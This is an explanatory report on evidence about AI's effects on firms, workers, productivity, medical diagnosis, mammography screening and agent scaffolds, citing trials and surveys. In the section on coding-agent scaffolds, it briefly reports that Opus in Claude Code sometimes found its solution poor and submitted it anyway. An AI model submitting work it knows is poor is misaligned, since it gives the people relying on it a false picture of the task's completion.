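By the end, the start-ups that had seen these examples reported an average of 8.8 uses of AI, against 6.1 in the control group. The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. The start-ups that had seen the examples also completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to have paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one of them, which used AI to classify contracts,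 check compliance and price bids. It went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks without hiring technical staff.

The revenue figure is a poor guide to the typical start-up, because the gains were largest among the top tenth. Suppose 90 of every 100 start-ups earn $1,000 and the other ten earn $50,000. If the workshops double the revenue of those ten and do nothing for the rest, average revenue still rises to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) listed revenue as a secondary outcome in their plan for the experiment, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*. Their main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and survival six months later, a date that had not yet arrived when they published in March 2026.

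The start-ups in the workshops also sought 39.5 percent less outside investment, although their demand for labour did not change. This is weaker evidence that they needed less money, because one of the companies they studied had used AI to put off raising capital, and some founders may have copied its plan.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that reorganisation matters in its own right, since both groups had the same models and technical training. It does not show what a better model would have done for the control group. An hour a week of examples was enough to give the start-ups what they lacked.

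Established firms would probably need more than examples. The median start-up in the experiment had four people, and its founders could change how it worked in a few days. An insurer that sees the FazeShift example still has to replace old software, retrain its clerks and agree with its auditors on who checks the exceptions. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment on large companies.

New firms may therefore reorganise first, as new factories did with electric motors. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared American start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. Those built around AI were 25 percent smaller, and their shares of managers and entry-level staff were about 15 percent lower, but investors valued them about as highly. The main reason was that they had put AI into the product they sold, which an established company can't easily do by giving its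 staff a chatbot. Investors' enthusiasm for AI may also have raised the valuations.

### Losses at established manufacturers

Older firms have experience with an earlier kind of AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, conducted with the US Census Bureau, of manufacturers' use of AI to inspect products, schedule production or predict machine failures. The data on AI use are from 2017 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and only about 23 percent of plants used any AI in 2021.

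Productivity fell at first. In the 2021 data, plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity than similar plants. Among about 55,000 firms, each compared with its own past between 2012 and 2017, the loss was around 2 percent.

Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster over the next four years in sales, employment and output per hour. The comparison excludes firms that closed, including any that failed partly because of AI. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the benefits of reorganisation come late.

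McElheran and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants. They relied on the finding that plants adopted more AI when their managers did not see a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. This method implies a productivity loss of 44 percent and a fall in profit of about $11 million, roughly the whole profit of an average plant. The researchers say the estimate applies to plants that were on the margin of adopting, about 3 percent of the sample. It may be too large even for those plants, because a manager who wrongly believes that the plant has all the skills it needs may make other bad decisions too.

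Losses were worst at plants at least 25 years old, where heavier use of AI led managers to drop practices that had worked. For example, frontline workers stopped reviewing performance figures, and fewer knew the production targets. The researchers attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to dropping these practices. Those plants had built complements to their previous way of working, and AI disrupted those complements.

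Some of the loss was real, not just an accounting error of the kind behind the J-curve. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods and bought more robots, as expected when one stage of production changes before the others are ready.

### How many firms use AI

Surveys since 2025 put the share of firms using AI anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, mostly because their questions differ. The largest American survey is run by the Census Bureau. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports from it that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function in the three months to January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. Firms expected the unweighted share to reach 22 percent within six months. Only about one in ten businesses responded, but the sample still included 117,000.

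The wording of the survey question made a large difference. TechInformed reports that the bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70 percent said their firms actively used AI. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, a British summary of international research, reports that 89 percent of organisations use AI somewhere in their operations. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists a study with a much lower figure, 11 percent of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, because it counted only firms with AI deeply integrated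 into their processes.

| Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Does the firm use AI to produce goods or services? (US, old Census wording) | about 10% |
| Does it use AI in any business function? (US, new Census wording) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employees | 32% |
| Do executives say that the firm actively uses AI? (four countries) | about 70% |
| Does the organisation use AI anywhere? (Productivity Institute summary) | 89% |
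| Has the firm integrated AI deeply into its processes? (S&P 500) | 11% |

The lower figures are more relevant to productivity, since complements matter most where AI is part of the main work. Among American firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three functions or fewer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* lists sales and marketing as the most common, at 52 percent, followed by strategy and IT. Production and distribution are among the least common. Two thirds of the firms using AI use it only to help people with their tasks, and AI has led to job cuts at 2 percent of firms.

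### What changed for Danish workers

Denmark has the most detailed evidence on what happens to workers after their employers adopt AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect early, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

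Chatbot use at work depended heavily on the employer. Among workers whose employers had done nothing about chatbots, 41 percent had used one at work and 7 percent did so daily. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent did so daily. Of these three measures, encouragement mattered most, though it costs almost nothing. Workers who got only training or only a company chatbot reported smaller benefits, perhaps because their employers had introduced these measures to prevent misuse.

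Chatbots also created work. About 8 percent of users took on new tasks where employers had done nothing to promote chatbot use, and about 17 percent did where employers had promoted it. Some of these tasks, such as drafting advertisements, produced new output. But about a third involved checking AI's work or complying with rules about it, and another quarter involved fitting chatbots into the workplace. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of them, mostly from dealing with students' use.

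Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how the pay of users and non-users changed after ChatGPT came out. Users earned 4 to 9 percent more than similar non-users, but the gap predated ChatGPT. After allowing for this, they could rule out an average effect on pay or hours larger than 2 percent after two years. They found no effect even among daily users or people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Employment, including that of young workers, changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere.

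Some workers moved to new occupations. By late 2024, Danish chatbot users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4 percent of a full-time job compared with non-users. Earnings of the users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. But those other workers included people who had stayed in their jobs, and changing occupation often brings a raise whether or not the worker uses a chatbot.

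This is strong evidence that chatbots had not yet changed pay or hours much, but weaker evidence about productivity. A firm could produce more without paying its staff more, and the company accounts available to the researchers ended in 2022. The data also end before coding agents spread in 2025, so they show the effect of chatbots rather than agents.

### Why common use has had small effects

More than 80 percent of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on productivity over the previous three years, and according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), about 90 percent saw none on employment. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. The expected productivity gain amounts to less than half a percentage point of extra growth a year.

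Limited use explains much of this. According to The Productivity Institute, most workers who use AI use it for no more than one or two hours a week. Professionals in one experiment finished writing tasks in 40 percent less time. At that rate, an hour and a half with AI replaces two and a half hours without it, which saves one hour in a 40-hour week, or 2.5 percent. This estimate is close to the average saving of 3 percent that Humlum and Vestergaard reported for Denmark in an earlier version of their study.

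Hazan reports that 36 percent of American workers used generative AI by December 2025. If each saved 2.5 percent of their hours, together they saved 0.9 percent of all hours worked, or 0.3 percentage points a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release. In a study by Workday, which sells business software, people spent 37 to 40 percent of their saved time reviewing and correcting what the AI had written. Subtracting that time leaves about 0.2 points a year, which is too little for most managers to notice.

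If the same workers used AI for ten hours a week and saved time at the same rate, the total saving would be about 6 percent of all hours, before subtracting time spent checking AI's output. One reason they use it so little is that their firms haven't reorganised. The Productivity Institute finds that only one in four organisations has changed how people work to make the most of AI, and fewer than half have got beyond pilot projects. Bytes Technology Group, a British technology company with an interest in firms spending more on AI, commissioned this research.

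Executives also blame the organisation. In Peck (2026), *AI's anti-change agents*, one human resources executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill without a clear account of what the money had bought. Banks are holding back because they might have to compensate customers if an AI agent bought something without permission. A better model might make fewer such mistakes, but banks would still need rules about who pays for them. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic named organisations' resistance to change as an obstacle to its growth.

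The other reason is that AI may not yet be good enough at the rest of the work, as with the consultants' harder task. A firm that has tried an AI tool on its claims process and found too many errors is right not to reorganise around it. Surveys rarely separate these two reasons, because in both cases the manager reports a pilot that went no further.

Faster work at one stage can also fail to raise output if the next stage can't keep up, as in the software teams whose reviewers fell behind. Outside software, customer demand can limit the gains. A marketing department that writes twice as many advertisements doesn't double its sales, especially if its competitors do the same.

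### American productivity since 2022

In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson calculates that American output per hour has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with about 1.5 percent in the 2010s. If the faster rate continued for a decade, income per person would be about 7 percent higher than at the old rate. Output per hour grew faster still during the computer boom of 1995–2004.

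Productivity growth began to accelerate several months before ChatGPT came out, when spending on AI was still small relative to the economy. That makes it harder to credit AI. Syverson points to another possible cause, the rise in new businesses and job changes as the pandemic ended. Workers who move to more productive firms raise output per hour without any new technology. He thinks AI may be contributing now, and that it becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts.

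The estimate of saved hours supports the same conclusion. Ordinary use of AI would add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year, which would explain about a quarter to two fifths of the 0.7-point acceleration, but only if workers turned all the time they saved into output. The share could be higher because the estimate leaves out coding agents.

Syverson compared how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth had risen since 2019 with the employment-weighted share of its firms that used AI in 2025. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors that used more AI, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakened it most, because its productivity rose sharply although few retailers used AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong and less likely to be due to chance. But excluding a sector because it doesn't fit a pattern can make a false pattern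 look real, and Syverson warns about the "thin statistical ice".

Hazan cites growth-accounting research that attributes about half of American productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and AI-related capital. That share includes ordinary software, and five of the years came before ChatGPT, so it does not measure AI's own effect.

### A J-curve or a small effect

Slow growth in measured productivity fits both a J-curve and a small effect of AI. The recent acceleration does not show which is correct, because most of it may have come from causes other than AI.

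One way to tell them apart is to estimate how much hidden investment the J-curve requires. If AI has raised productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points a year and uncounted investment has hidden all of the gain, that investment must have risen by about 0.5 percent of national output every year. After three years, American firms would be spending an extra 1.5 percent of output, or about $450 billion a year, on training and redesign. That is roughly the full-time work of 2.4 million people, which a survey of how employees spend their time should be able to detect. The Danish survey shows that such work exists, but not how many hours it takes.

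Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, tried to measure these assets directly. They used workers' job descriptions to estimate how much lasting knowledge of its own operations each firm was building. They found that investment in AI raised productivity, and that the gains came from jobs in which people with AI skills built this knowledge. This is good evidence that the hidden assets are real, but it does not show that they are large enough to hide a substantial national gain.

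An easier test is to look at profits. A firm that redesigns its work pays for it at once and earns the return later, so its profit margin should fall and then recover. Peck reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, finds flat margins and revenue per worker at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Flat margins are more consistent with a small effect than with heavy investment. But the average includes many firms that have not reorganised, and early gains at some firms could offset costs at others.

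The best test would follow the same firms for several years and record their spending on reorganisation and their output. The J-curve predicts that the firms that spend most will fall behind at first and later overtake the rest, as McElheran and colleagues found among manufacturers that survived. If AI's effect is small, those firms should never pull ahead. Bonney and colleagues found that American firms with wider use of AI performed better commercially, but successful firms also have more money to spend on AI.

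Better AI models complicate even this test. If productivity jumps in 2028, the jump will look like the rising part of a J-curve, but it could also come from models that can do work the 2025 models could not. To tell the two apart, economists could compare firms that reorganised early with firms that only then started using AI. If the early firms do much better with the same new model, their earlier investment is raising their productivity. If the newcomers catch up within a few months, the improvement in the model mattered more.

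## Medical chatbots and AI-read mammograms

Medical researchers can measure what an AI tool achieves more directly than economists can inside companies, because they can randomly assign people to use the tool or do without it, then check the results against a diagnosis. Two trials published in early 2026 had different results. In one, chatbots gave members of the public no measurable help, even though the chatbots alone could nearly always name a relevant illness. In the other, Swedish breast clinics used AI to decide which mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) a second radiologist should read, and they found more cancers with far less reading.

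### Asking a chatbot for a diagnosis

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine that they were ill. Each person read one or two of ten short cases, such as one about a student with a severe headache. They then said what care they needed, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Three doctors had written the cases and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that fitted. Participants' answers about conditions counted as correct if they included at least one from that list.

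The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups each had one chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service's website. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the cases and asked it the same two questions directly.

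| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

The Decoder reports that 47 percent of the control group named a relevant condition. This is consistent with the journal article, in which the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

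The models could clearly name conditions, but on their own they picked the right level of care in only 56 percent of cases on average. Even a perfect interface would therefore have left many users with the wrong advice.

### Where the conversations went wrong

During the conversations, the models named a relevant condition about 69 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when they had the full text. Users included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 points between the full text and the conversations, and by at least 34 more between the conversations and the final answers.

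The first loss came largely from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. One person with the gallstones case never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others, whose case was a bleed around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The researchers count the differing advice as inconsistency in the model, but sudden onset is an important sign of such a bleed, and a doctor would have asked about it.

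*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) defines the preformulation gap as the difference between what a patient first says and a case that contains the facts needed for a diagnosis. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

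The second loss came from how people used the answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of those were correct. Of the conditions that users listed at the end, 38.7 percent were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". The scoring slightly exaggerates this loss, because users listed only 1.33 conditions each on average and a shorter list is less likely to include a correct one.

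The participants received £2.25 to imagine an illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them either more or less carefully. The cases also covered common conditions, which a health website handles well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked through harder cases. Their top diagnosis was correct 77.5 percent of the time with a language model and 32.4 percent without one. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, they scored 85 percent with the model and zero without it. Medical students know better than most patients which symptoms matter and which suggestions make sense, so the user's own training can complement the model.

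### Chatbots that ask the questions

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024 and are now well behind the best. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The closest is a Chinese trial that compared people who looked for health information using an AI chatbot with people who used an ordinary internet search. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists it as completed.

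In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker. All five used the same model, Google's Gemini, but conducted the conversation differently. In the basic version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four were designed to draw out more information. Two worked from the standard questions that medical students learn, and two chose their own questions.

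A version's answer counted as correct if its first five diagnoses included the one the participant had received from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the basic one, and each was more accurate than it. Standard questions led to slightly higher accuracy than the model's own questions (77.5 versus 72.1 percent), but the difference could be due to chance. Clinicians who read the same transcripts were less accurate than the AI, although they couldn't ask questions of their own.

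This is good evidence that an interface can bring out capability a model already has, and the change required little more than a different prompt. But it covers only the first of the two losses, because Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it. They also relied on people to report their own diagnoses accurately.

A second Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two agents that took them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations more complete than the plain chatbot's, and the agents' users more often felt prepared and knew what to ask. But users' feelings are a poor guide to how much a chatbot helped them. In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing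 than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions.

### One radiologist or two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for breast screening, and two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to a new procedure in which software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists to check.

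Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent with standard reading. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a clear result. The trial's earlier results had already shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a reduction of 44 percent.

The trial mainly tested whether AI reading would lead to more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening is due. The AI group had 82 and the control group had 93. Adjusted for group size, the rate was 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the uncertainty range ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The result narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance for accepting the new procedure, which was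 to rule out a rate more than 20 percent higher.

Those figures also imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The AI group also had fewer invasive and fewer large interval cancers, but the numbers are small. The trial gives strong evidence that AI saves work and improves detection, but so far only weak evidence that it improves health.

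### How much came from the new procedure

One group in the trial got both the new procedure and the marks on the images, while the other got neither, so the trial can't directly separate their effects. Other studies allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

The saving in work came from the change in procedure, because marking an image does not remove a reading. Standard practice needs two readings per examination. A 44 percent cut leaves 1.12, so only about 12 percent of examinations can have gone to two radiologists. A clinic without AI could save as much work by choosing 12 percent of examinations at random for a second reading, but it would miss more cancers. In Danish data reported in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first radiologist alone found 63.7 percent of cancers, and two together found 73.9 percent, almost the same as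 in the Swedish control group. At those rates, choosing at random would find about 65 percent.

The saving is safe because the AI gives most cancers its highest scores. In a Norwegian sample described in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, one system gave its top score of ten to 80 percent of the cancers but to only about 9 percent of the examinations without cancer. If the Swedish software sorted images equally well, two radiologists still read four fifths of the cancers, and single reading of the rest would have lowered detection by only about 2 percentage points.

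The extra cancers are harder to explain. Detection rose by almost 7 points, though sending fewer images to a second radiologist should have reduced it slightly. The marks may have pointed radiologists to cancers they would have missed, or radiologists may have looked harder at images they knew the software had rated high-risk.

Studies of AI as a simple aid give mixed results. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which AI raised the share of cancers found from 83 to 86 percent without slowing radiologists down. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the share fell from 81 to 75 percent with AI, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 67 to 86 percent. Half of the examinations in that study showed cancer, and the radiologists were much more likely to suspect it than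 in ordinary screening. The original screening readings of the same images had found only 61 percent of the cancers. Such tests are therefore a weak guide to how the AI's marks affected screening in Sweden.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, which used AI in a different procedure. Two radiologists read every image without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send an image to their final discussion even if neither had picked it. This procedure did better than two radiologists alone, so the software can help without marking anything on the images, but every image still needed two readings.

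Adding a model to a clinic's existing routine does not always produce a clear benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where some clinicians had a language model built into their patient records. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 percent in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model, but the uncertainty range included no effect. Because failures were rare, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The model advised clinicians, whereas the mammogram software in Sweden also decided how many radiologists would read each image.

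The Swedish redesign was small. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls adoption "a rather low bar" because clinics mostly have to connect the software to their existing systems, and many Swedish regions have already begun. But testing took almost five years, from the first woman's enrolment in April 2021 to the final results. The software that produced the effect already existed when the trial began, so the wait was for a procedure and evidence that it was safe.

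### Tests without users

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted their result. They scored the models on 236 questions from a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, all about the same conditions as the cases. The models mostly passed, but in several instances a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the case right.

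Tests with simulated patients were also misleading. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models, and these patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as real people. Their success rate on a given case did not predict that of real users.

A model's score when tested alone can greatly overstate how much it helps ordinary people, because the tester has already described the problem and nobody has to choose among the answers. The Swedish software avoided both problems because it received a complete image every time and a trained radiologist judged its suggestions. Measuring how much a chatbot will help the public requires testing it with the public, but testing a model alone can also understate what skilled people could do with the same model and better tools. Paying the Oxford participants cost only about £2,900,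 but the doctors' and researchers' time will have cost far more.

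## One model under several scaffolds

Google's trial of symptom checkers held the model fixed and changed only the software around it. Researchers have made the same kind of comparison many times with agents, running one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. The gap between scaffolds ranges from almost zero to 28 percentage points.

### What a scaffold does

A scaffold runs the commands that a model writes and keeps a record of what has happened, because the model retains nothing between calls. Researchers call the simplest design ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. To fix a program that prints the wrong date, for example, the scaffold sends the model the task and a list of commands. The model replies with a sentence of reasoning and one command, such as a search for the word "date" in the program's files. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the record and sends the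 whole record back. The model then opens a file, changes a line and runs the program's tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the record and the model tries again. The loop ends when the model submits its work, or when the scaffold stops it for using too much time or money.

Other scaffolds add steps before each action. In Triframe, which METR uses in its tests, one call to the model asks for advice on strategy, several more each propose an action, and others compare and rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. The same model can do all of this under different instructions. With three proposals and two raters, each action takes six calls instead of one, but a rater might stop the agent from rewriting a function that the rest of the program depends on.

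A scaffold also controls what the model reads. Each command adds text to the record, and on a long task the record becomes too long for the model to take in at once. The scaffold then has to drop or summarise older entries, and it may drop a line the model needs. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list other common parts of scaffolds: written guides to particular kinds of task, steps in which the model criticises its own work, rules for calling other models, and ways of producing several answers and choosing among them.

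### The first measurements

The command line was designed for people and may suit a model badly. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SWE-agent*, using GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. A task counts as solved if the repaired program passes tests that the model can't see. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 percent of the tasks with a plain command line and 18 percent with SWE-agent, a scaffold the team designed for models.

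SWE-agent showed the model 100 lines of a file at a time and returned short lists of search results. Its editing command replaced a range of lines, displayed the result and rejected any change that broke the rules of the programming language. Yang and colleagues then removed or changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
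| Full record kept, with no shortening of older entries | 15.0% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Plain command line | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent without its editing command | 10.3% |

Each percentage point is three tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But giving the model more information often made the results worse. Showing search results one by one, as a person's code editor does, led to worse results than offering no search commands, because the model went through every result and used up its budget.

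A few months before SWE-agent, Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure such improvements on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They covered tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. For each, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a scaffold raises a score from 60 to 70, and an unaided model needs ten times the training compute to reach 70, the gain is ten.

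One agent scaffold improved results on a set of short programming exercises by as much as training the model with more than ten times the compute would have, but running it cost about 80 times as much as a simple prompt. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so ten times the training would have cost about $500 million. If a simple prompt costs one cent, the scaffold costs 80 cents, which is cheap for someone with one hard task but expensive for a company that answers millions of questions. The estimates are rough because they come from other researchers' published results, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

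### Large effects on GAIA and on an agent leaderboard

GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants. Its questions require an agent to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 of these questions, with three attempts per question in each of three scaffolds.

One scaffold was ReAct. In another, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out from a fresh start. The last split the work among a planner that wrote the next steps, an actor that carried them out and submitted an answer, and a rater that either accepted the answer or sent it back with a reason. If the answer was sent back, the planner revised the plan. The table shows accuracy on the harder questions. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's models, from strongest to weakest.

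| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points | 1 point |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points | 3 points |
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 11 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 4 points |

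Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Instead Opus, the strongest Anthropic model, had the largest gap of all.

However, the ReAct scaffold had a web browser but no search tool or text editor, while both planning scaffolds had search and an editor but no browser. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. The last column compares the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools. Opus's score differed by 1 point between them and Haiku's by 26. Opus could work with either design, but Haiku did badly when it had to follow a plan it had written before looking anything up. This supports Starace's prediction within the Anthropic family, though Gemini was more sensitive to the scaffold than the weaker Sonnet.

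The table leaves out 314 runs that ended when Anthropic's service returned an error. All of them used an Anthropic model in a planning scaffold. Counting them as wrong answers cuts the largest gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. The error tended to occur after the testing software had dropped older entries from the record, which happens in long runs, and long runs are probably on harder questions. Leaving out the failed runs therefore probably makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are, and the true gap is likely to be between 14 and 28 points. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. The gaps might have been smaller with it on, because a model that reasons at length can plan without a separate planning step.

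Gundlach and colleagues compared scaffolds by cost as well as accuracy, using public results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Researchers had run 18 models on several benchmarks, usually in one general scaffold and one made for the benchmark. The benchmark and the price of a run together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Adding the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model did.

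In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general one for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues, who call their analysis a first pass, estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds was equivalent to roughly two years of price declines. The cost comparison comes from charts of the best accuracy each scaffold reached at each price, so the two results may come from different models. Most specialised scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether the scaffold was good or the tasks were unusual.

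### Small effects in two tests of coding agents

Coding companies have worked hard on their own scaffolds, and critics expected these to beat the simple ones METR uses to measure time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In February 2026 METR tested the critics' expectation by running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe.

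Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random samples of its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Giving Opus four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed the result.

One reason may be that the companies designed these products for users who check in on the work, and METR's tasks have no such user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus in Claude Code sometimes made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR says small changes to the instructions might have helped moderately.

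Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran a larger comparison on 642 programming tasks from a benchmark they had repaired because many of its tests marked correct work as wrong. They ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download, at their highest reasoning settings in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

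| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues then calculated that the choice of task explained 32 percent of the variance in success and failure, the model 2.7 percent and the scaffold 0.3 percent. Most of the rest was variation from one run to the next. Only Inkling, the weakest model, did much worse in the wrong scaffold.

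The scaffold had a larger effect on cost, which depends on the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds, so the saving depended on the model.

### Why the results differ

A scaffold's measured effect depends first on the baseline. If three scaffolds score 30, 60 and 65 percent, the best one adds 35 points over the worst and 5 points over the middle one. Gundlach and colleagues measured most effects against a general scaffold in which the model has to write a Python program for every action, even a web search. They note that many of the scaffolds would have looked far better still against a baseline without tools. METR used much stronger baselines, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, because its early measurements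 suggested that each model did better in that scaffold.

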